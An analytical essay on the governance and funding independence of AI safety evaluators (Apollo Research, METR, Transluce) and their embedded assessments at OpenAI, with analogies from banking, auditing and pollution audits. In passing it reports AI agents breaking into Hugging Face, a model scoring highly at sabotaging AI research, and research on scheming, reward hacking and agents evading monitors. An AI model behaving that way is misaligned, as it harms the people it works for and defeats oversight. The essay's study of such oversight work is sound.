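Apollo promised a separate product team to turn its research into tools, while its research side kept growing. A separate team protects researchers' time, because managers can't quietly assign researchers to a customer's problem. But it doesn't by itself control what the two sides tell each other or who decides what they work on.

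Philanthropy would continue to pay for some of the research and governance work. This funding matters most for work that no customer wants. Apollo did not say how large that share would be, and donors may lose interest in a company that has investors.

An outside firm valued the non-profit's intellectual property, and the new company bought what it wanted at that price. Donors had paid for this research, so the founders could not take it with them without paying for it. But Apollo chose the valuer and did not publish the price, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the non-profit got a fair deal. Apollo also mentioned no conditions on how the company may use what it bought. If the non-profit had kept the intellectual property and licensed it to the company, it could have set such conditions and withdrawn the licence if the company broke them. Instead it received money to spend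 on its mission, though Apollo had not yet decided how.

### What one vote in three can block

The last safeguard is that Apollo designated the third and sixth board seats as "mission seats", for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. The board had three seats at the time of the conversion, so he had one vote in three.

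If Apollo follows the usual rules for a Delaware company, its board decides by a majority vote of the directors at a meeting. Kokotajlo then could not block anything the other two directors agree on, such as a sale to a frontier developer, a change in research priorities or a recommendation to sell the whole company. His vote would decide a matter only when they disagree. He could slow some decisions, because the board needs every director's written consent to act without a meeting. He could also inspect the company's records, and his resignation would attract attention.

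His position weakens as the board grows towards six. With three directors, he needs one of the other two to stop a proposal. With five, a proposal needs three votes, so he needs two of the other four to stop it. At six, the second mission director joins and a proposal needs four votes, so the two mission directors need one of the other four.

The special mandate gives mission directors no extra votes. It protects them from complaints that they neglected investors, but the directors of any PBC already have wide freedom to turn down a profitable deal. Requiring a mission director's consent for decisions such as selling the company or giving up PBC status would protect the mission much more. Apollo said in January that it was working on further governance mechanisms, but it does not appear to have announced any since. It also does not appear to have published who appoints the mission directors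 and who can remove them. If a majority of shareholders can remove them, investors have power over directors who are supposed to be independent of them.

### The case for profitable safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave his reasons in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), published alongside the announcement. By AGI he means AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take an expert six months. He argues that some tools make such systems safer and also make money, and that a company can develop these tools better than a charity. This works only if improving the product for customers also reduces extreme risks, and he calls a for-profit company "an actively bad idea" where it doesn't.

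He thinks the two go together in some fields, partly because he expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems. A monitor that checks an AI agent's commands today should still be useful when the agent is more capable, since agents will probably still use ordinary code and English to interact with other software. Ordinary business problems also overlap with extreme ones. Many companies want to stop an agent from leaking their data, and far fewer look for signs of scheming, but a well-calibrated monitor for the first problem can be adapted to the second.

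Hobbhahn also thought that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would provide such sums faster than donors. The forum essay *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* illustrates the risk of losing a donor with the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022.

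If these products are profitable, other companies might build them anyway. Hobbhahn replied that this would take years, and that companies interested only in profit would react to failures after they happened, which is too late for a catastrophe. He seems to have been partly wrong about the timing, since by September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had their own monitors for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. But Apollo found vulnerabilities when it attacked OpenAI's monitor, so he may have been right that safety specialists could still contribute.

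One commenter, who was also thinking of building monitors, worried that "safety monitors" might really be a way to make AI reliable enough for businesses, which might otherwise use it less. Someone from Apollo's side agreed that good monitors would probably make AI products more useful, but argued that they would hardly affect the frontier, where hundreds of people work full-time on making models more capable. The commenter answered that more useful products would still make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. This disagreement resembles the one about RLHF, and Apollo's reply doesn't fully address the commenter's concern.

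Another commenter asked why Apollo had chosen to be a PBC, since an ordinary company can also turn down profits and may appeal more to investors. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had cared about PBC status when Fulcrum raised its first round, and thought the same was true of a second start-up. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that Apollo gave up very little money by becoming a PBC instead of an ordinary company.

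### Whether the research drifts towards what sells

The forum essay on for-profit safety work quotes Kat Woods, who argues that a non-profit structure distorts an organisation's incentives slightly and a for-profit structure distorts them massively. Customers usually pay to solve their own problems, not to benefit the rest of the world.

Hobbhahn has the same worry, which he calls "getting pulled sideways". In one of his examples, a company sells safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for capability tests and training environments and pay more for them. In another, the developers are too small a market, so the company makes products for ordinary businesses that have no clear connection to extreme risks. He points out that there is always an argument for the next step, such as that the extra revenue could pay for safety research or that the company might learn something useful from the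 new product. These arguments are sometimes true, and he admits he is personally concerned about motivated reasoning. One commenter on his essay even advised founders to build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more capital and a larger team.

Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced the company's product, Watcher, four weeks after the conversion. Watcher checks a coding agent's actions before they run and blocks risky ones, such as deleting a company's data or pushing private code to a public site. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, it catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. It has a free version and a paid one for large organisations.

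Watcher now monitors trillions of tokens a month for "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Hobbhahn's second warning was about customers like these, but Apollo argues that the work carries over to extreme risks. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it said its monitoring team works on everyday failures such as leaked secrets as well as on scheming, uses what it learns from customers to improve its monitors, and publishes findings that AI developers can use.

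That argument is plausible but largely untested. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes default settings tuned on tens of thousands of real agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. A monitor could do very well on those and still miss a future model that deliberately works around it. The best evidence would be tests against agents trying to evade Watcher, with results that don't get much worse as the agents become more capable.

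There is also some evidence against drift. In the same May update, Apollo ranked tests of existing models second, behind research into how scheming arises and whether future models will be harder to align. Developers pay for tests of models they are about to release, while the more basic research has less obvious buyers. But Apollo had been a company for only four months by then, and investor pressure usually grows when a company needs its next round of funding.

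### Whether customers get softer findings

Apollo generally charges the companies it assesses. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which it published two months before the conversion, sets out four rules:

- Apollo asks for a fair market price and refuses work where its pay depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it assesses or expects to assess.
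- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its assessment.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but they do not remove the hope of repeat business. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised a different set of rules for evaluators on similar grounds. An evaluator may fear losing future access if its report is critical, and its staff may hope for jobs at the company it evaluates. He notes that the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Apollo's published rule on financial interests doesn't specify whether it covers recent employment or a pending job offer.

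Apollo doesn't appear to have been lenient with AI companies since the conversion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that beat human baselines. Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But this evidence is limited because outsiders cannot see any findings that Apollo toned down or left out.

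The developer can also soften the findings afterwards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, that it had the final say on what appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Evaluators also needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

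Apollo has better terms for its current work at OpenAI. Under the agreement it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

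Apollo will publish two reports of its own. According to the terms thezvi reproduces, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

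OpenAI keeps a lot of control over what Apollo sees. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others, and it can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would discourage an employee who wanted to point out something embarrassing. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

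Apollo's right to explain these limits is probably its best protection against softened findings. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether "we found no subversion" meant that Apollo looked everywhere or that OpenAI showed it very little. But the right doesn't give Apollo any more access, and Apollo has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The two have done several research projects together, including tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Apollo's home page also carries praise from an OpenAI co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. This is normal for a company that wants clients, but it is awkward here because Apollo is supposed to be inspecting OpenAI.

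### How investment banks separated research from sales

In the 1990s, investment banks employed both analysts who told investors which shares to buy and bankers who earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. The bankers wanted favourable research because it helped them win business, and they often influenced analysts' pay. Investigators later found emails in which analysts disparaged shares they were recommending to the public.

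Under the Global Research Settlement of April 2003, ten large US banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to build a firewall between their research and investment banking businesses. Bankers lost their say in what analysts were paid and which companies they covered. Analysts moved to separate offices under separate managers and could no longer help pitch for banking business. Compliance staff had to supervise many of the remaining conversations between bankers and analysts. The banks also had to give their customers research from independent firms for five years. Federal courts made these terms binding, so a bank that broke them could be taken back to court.

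There was good evidence of bias before the settlement. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that, among companies that had recently gone public, shares recommended by the bank that had managed the sale did worse than shares recommended by other brokers, and that investors did not fully allow for the bias. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) studied recommendations from 1996 to mid-2003 and found that independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year. The banks did better on "hold" and "sell" recommendations, so their analysts were probably no less skilled, but too generous with "buy".

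The settlement helped only partly. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that a banking relationship no longer made an analyst more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation. But analysts whose bank had such a relationship were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one, and recommendations overall became less informative. An AI evaluator behind a good firewall might likewise stop overpraising its customers but still be reluctant to criticise them.

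Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared banks inside and outside the settlement in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. Bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled. It remained strong at the others, even though the industry's self-regulators had introduced new rules on the same conflict. The banks that settled had also paid large penalties and suffered bad publicity, so the firewall may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result counts against relying on a voluntary firewall with no outside enforcer.

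### What Apollo's firewall lacks

Apollo has published some of the elements of such a firewall, but not the ones that would separate its evaluators from its sales.

| | Banks in the 2003 settlement | Apollo's published safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Separate offices and managers | A separate product team, but one monitoring team contains both research and product staff |
| Pay | No link between analysts' pay and banking revenue | No fees that depend on results; no published rule on staff bonuses or shares |
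| Information | Compliance staff supervise contacts | A general rule to share sensitive information with few people; no published barrier between evaluators and product staff |
| Budget | Bankers have no say in it | Some philanthropic funding; share not published |
| Findings | Bankers have no say in them | No published rule on who approves them |
| Enforcer | Regulators and a court | One mission director in three |

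The gap on pay matters more now that Apollo is a company. Staff at start-ups usually own shares or options. If Apollo's evaluators do, they gain when Apollo wins a contract from a developer they are assessing. The rule on financial interests keeps someone who owns OpenAI shares from assessing OpenAI, but it does not apply to shares in Apollo.

The gap on information is harder to close because sharing information is part of Apollo's business plan. In May, Apollo described the monitoring team's research and product groups as feeding into each other, and its staff page lists Hobbhahn under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product". Cutting off that exchange would remove one of the main benefits he claimed for having a product, real data on how agents fail. A firewall would make more sense between the people who assess frontier developers and everyone who works on Watcher.

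Such a wall would also help with a conflict in the opposite direction. Watcher does much the same job as the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their coding agents. Apollo has tested both monitors for weaknesses, and it presents that work on its home page under the same heading as Watcher. An evaluator with a rival product may be tempted to judge too harshly, or to borrow ideas from what it is shown, and Apollo's work inside OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's monitoring systems. Nothing suggests that Apollo did either. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations handle a similar problem when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation. Apollo has not published an equivalent rule.

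Apollo's policy is to charge the companies it assesses for the assessments. It has not named any frontier developer as a customer for Watcher, and its descriptions of Watcher's customers suggest other kinds of business. But it has not ruled out selling Watcher to frontier developers, and in January it said that in offering its product it would give priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Its ban on taking other money from companies it assesses, as grants or investments, wouldn't cover a software subscription.

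A promise not to sell Watcher to any developer whose models Apollo assesses would close that gap. Apollo would probably lose little revenue at present, since the two developers best placed to buy Watcher have built their own monitors. The harm to safety could be greater, because Hobbhahn believes that safety work matters most inside the companies building AGI, and their most capable models may never run anywhere else. Apollo could reduce that harm by giving those companies its monitoring research for free, as it already does when it publishes its findings.

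## METR and Transluce: limits on who may pay an evaluator

Apollo charges the companies it assesses, but two of the other groups working inside OpenAI do not. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies. Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how models behave and builds tools for doing so, allows itself to sell evaluations to AI companies but has not yet sold one. The two also have different rules about donations from AI company employees.

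### Why it matters who pays an evaluator

Most people who rely on an evaluator's judgement of a company's model can't repeat the tests. By contrast, if Goodfire sells a hospital a tool for examining a diagnostic model, the hospital can try the tool and stop paying if it doesn't work. The company whose model is evaluated could check the judgement, but it usually prefers a favourable one. If that company also pays the evaluator, the evaluator's income comes from a party that benefits from leniency, and the people harmed by that leniency can't detect it.

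An evaluator decides which risks to test, how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something, and how to word an ambiguous finding. A slightly generous choice at each step can produce a misleading report, even if every sentence in it is true and nobody asked for a false result.

Outside evaluation is still a small field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some of this funding.

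### Transluce: take the money and disclose it

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, opens by prohibiting Transluce from accepting money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits. The second condition is useful because a funder who can't edit a report might still pay an evaluator to avoid a subject.

The next clause allows Transluce to take money from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations or products, if it meets certain conditions:

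- Every year it publishes the share of its revenue that came from them.
- It says when a developer has paid for an evaluation, and requires the developer to say so too, for instance when the developer shows the results to a regulator.
- It may accept free computing, but discloses this in any research that used it.

In 2025, Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees. These were personal donations without conditions, and none came from the companies themselves.

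The third clause applies when Transluce evaluates a particular system so that the public can hold its developer to account. Employees, board members and contractors who work on the evaluation must report possible conflicts of interest. Transluce then takes them off the evaluation or has someone scrutinise their work. Nobody may take part if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant. Transluce also states with its results whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either.

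Under the fourth clause, Transluce as an organisation does not own shares in AI developers or anything else whose value depends directly on theirs. The last clause defines a "developer employee" narrowly, as someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. A donor who left Anthropic last month and still holds a large stake in it doesn't count, although that donor has the same interest in a favourable report as a former colleague who stayed. People with large stakes in AI companies may therefore supply more than 38% of Transluce's revenue.

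An unconditional gift gives the donor no right to influence the recipient, and Transluce's donors may well want it to be tough. But the 32% came from Anthropic's employees, and much of what they can give away probably depends on Anthropic's value, so a report that badly damaged the company could shrink Transluce's income even if no donor resented it. Transluce is also now assessing OpenAI, after receiving over five times as much from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as from OpenAI's own employees.

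Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers take it into account, but they may not know how much to discount the report. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advice about coins in a jar is very different from a safety report by an organisation with a reputation to lose, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

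### METR: refuse the money but take the tokens

METR relies on donations and refuses any "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. Wealthy people often give through funds that they advise but no longer legally own, and the phrase "at the direction of" covers those gifts. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

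METR once had, or at least considered, a looser rule. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Transluce's 38% would have met the second condition, but under METR's present rule Transluce would have had to replace all of that money.

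Such a rule costs an evaluator money it could use to hire staff. Barnes said that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising partly limited hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR competes for staff with the companies it evaluates, but refuses donations from people who became rich through those companies.

| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
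| Payment from AI developers | Refuses it | Allows it with disclosure; no paid evaluations so far |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them, and gifts they direct | Allows them; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free computing or model use | Accepts it | Accepts it and discloses it in the research |

METR's rule is better for an organisation that can afford it. It removes a conflict of interest that Transluce only reports, and anyone can understand it without reading a policy. But it still allows gifts from investors in AI companies, and METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies it studies. Both organisations wrote their own rules. METR seems to have tightened its rule without needing anyone's permission, and could presumably loosen it the same way.

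### A standard written by evaluators

METR and Transluce both use *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a group of twelve organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. Stosz is the standard's first author, and his co-authors include people from METR and from SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

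AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Evaluators must at least be free to ask the model any question, and ideally have access to its internals. They need enough computing power and time for thorough, exploratory tests. They also decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

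Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested may not have organisational or financial control of the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts that bear on the evaluation. A checklist helps it do so.

Evaluators can meet these conditions and still charge for their work. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of running its tests and takes nothing from others. It states in each public report which arrangement applied, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. An evaluator that charges only its costs has less to lose than one that makes a profit, although it may still need the money to keep its staff.

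The forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on all frontier developers to let independent evaluators work inside them, and sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and don't pay them according to what they find.
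2. Companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to time-limited redactions for a few stated reasons.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

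The auditor Arthur Andersen shows why an evaluator's other business with a company matters. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Disputing Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. An evaluator that sells software to the company it evaluates has a similar conflict of interest, even if the evaluation is free.

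The letter's condition would apply to Apollo if Apollo sold its monitoring product to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's first mission director, signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did three of Transluce's leaders. But Transluce's own policy allows it to sell products to developers it evaluates if it discloses the revenue. Transluce could remove this inconsistency by adding a sentence to its policy, which would have cost it nothing in 2025, when it had no revenue from developers. The word "significant" would also need a numerical definition.

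### Bak-Coleman's objections, checked against the standard

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum in two blog posts, doubts that its members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties among AI companies, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

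He also applies METR's own test to the forum's members. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. METR wrote this test for staff working on a particular assessment, but the same question is reasonable for funders. His map doesn't show that any evaluator was lenient with a company, and he doesn't claim that it does. He argues that the public needs grounds for trust, and that a charity standing between an investor and an evaluator may not provide them.

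People involved in the forum sent him AEF-1 in response, and he wrote his second post about it. He found many gaps in it, most of which are real.

The checklist question about jobs is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman is right that this doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or is negotiating to join it. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026 as the company prepared to go public. METR's answer of "No" to the checklist question was literally correct, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

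But AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and job talks surely count as one. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR apparently disclosed them. In another of his examples, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. This was not on the report's checklist, so readers seem to have been less well informed. A general duty depends on evaluators noticing their own conflicts, which people are bad at. It would be easy to add a question to the checklist about recent employers and pending job offers.

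**Competitors.** The clause on control covers only the company whose system is being evaluated. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire would fall under the same disclosure rule. This gap matters too, because an evaluator funded by a rival may be too harsh rather than too kind.

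The standard covers shares held by a spouse or dependant. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister before he assesses her company, and no question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty probably would, if the evaluator were honest about it.

Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clause on control wouldn't prevent this, because a donor who owns shares in a developer is not the developer. Transluce's published percentages partly address the problem, but only for current employees. It may be the hardest problem to solve completely, since evaluators may not know what their donors own, and much of the philanthropy behind AI safety comes from fortunes made in AI.

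Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' fear of losing access after a critical report. That is true, and better drafting would not help much, because evaluators apply the standard to themselves and the company decides whom to invite. The open letter's condition on retaliation addresses the problem, but only the companies can carry it out.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems on 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. OpenAI's programme of 16 November set separate terms for each of its four assessors and gave none of them employee-like access.

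METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). It sets its own priorities within that run. It can test saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. According to the terms that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have also "preliminarily agreed" on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

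Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure it is trained on). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI vets the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

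OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so these grounds for removal are much broader than the open letter's, which allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce otherwise has editorial control. It will list the access requests OpenAI declined, and it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

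Under a stricter rule, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders may know least about these models, and the public report would omit anything alarming that Transluce found in them. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This is a valuable safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's managers, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has done so.

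Critics said the terms fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees show evaluators what they are missing. Another critic, thezvi, pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

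Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who thought the firings might also discourage remaining staff from speaking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise.

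OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not "employee-like" and calls the pilot a first step.

It is an improvement on what evaluators usually get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that many outside groups test models through the same public interface as any customer, or get short access to an unreleased model, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Even the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, two of them from METR, had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

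### Dependence without payment

Neither METR nor Transluce will earn anything from OpenAI, but both still depend on it for access. Transluce plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access. OpenAI has not finalised the terms, so Transluce may be writing up its first assessment while it negotiates the second. METR could be in the same position with its second assessment.

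Suppose, as an invented example, that each assessment has a 90% chance of leading to another. The evaluator can then expect 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 more. If one harsh report permanently cuts that chance to 60%, the evaluator can expect only 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 more. If the report cuts the chance only for the next assessment, after which it returns to 90%, the evaluator can expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6 more. So even a brief reaction from the company can reduce a critical evaluator's expected future work by a third, without the company ever threatening it. For a group that exists to study frontier models, losing that work may hurt more than losing a fee.

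Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and asked who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access that each relied on. They treated a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasted, but free computing from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw it. Projects that designed their own tests but lacked control over these resources were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition, under which an evaluator is independent only if it can keep going without a provider's approval. But the definition is sensible, and METR's free tokens would fit their description of partial control.

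METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company's control over access can limit an evaluator's report even when no money is involved. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

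The same report is some evidence that METR has not become lenient. It came out weeks after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, which made the finding awkward. But McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and potential buyers of Anthropic's shares might have welcomed news of fast progress. A better test would be whether METR published a finding that Anthropic badly wanted to keep private.

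Evaluators also have some power over the companies they evaluate. A company that dropped METR after a harsh report would look as if it had something to hide, and praise from an evaluator known to be lenient does little for a company's reputation. The risk of looking bad protects famous evaluators more than obscure ones, and only if outsiders learn why the relationship ended.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the company and the evaluator agree on access to systems, information and staff before the review begins, so that the company can't restrict it after a worrying discovery. A contract could extend this to later reviews by fixing the number and scope of several assessments at the start. For example, OpenAI could have settled the 2027 terms with Transluce before the pilot. An evaluator can refuse money on its own, but it needs the company's agreement to set these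 terms.

### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to fix such a relationship comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there must send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

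About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians revisited some of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so dishonest auditors alone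 don't explain the false reports under the old system.

This last finding matters for METR and Transluce because their defenders often cite the integrity of their staff. Integrity helps, but the Gujarat auditors' behavior also depended heavily on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The experiment changed all three together, so it can't show how much each mattered. METR's rule covers only payment. OpenAI still picks its assessors, and nobody repeats their tests.

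Other parts of the experiment are hard to copy in AI. A technician can measure smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit, but deception in a language model has no agreed limit, and two competent teams may test for it differently. Evaluators told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do much the same job. AI has only a few frontier developers, and perhaps fewer groups that could do METR's work, so random assignment might send a company an evaluator with the wrong skills.

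A central funding pool is easier to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or select the vendors that do. If AI companies had to pay into the pool regardless of what evaluators found, an evaluator could live on industry money without needing any one company's goodwill, and could afford to turn down gifts from the companies' employees. A second team could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests, which would at least catch careless work.

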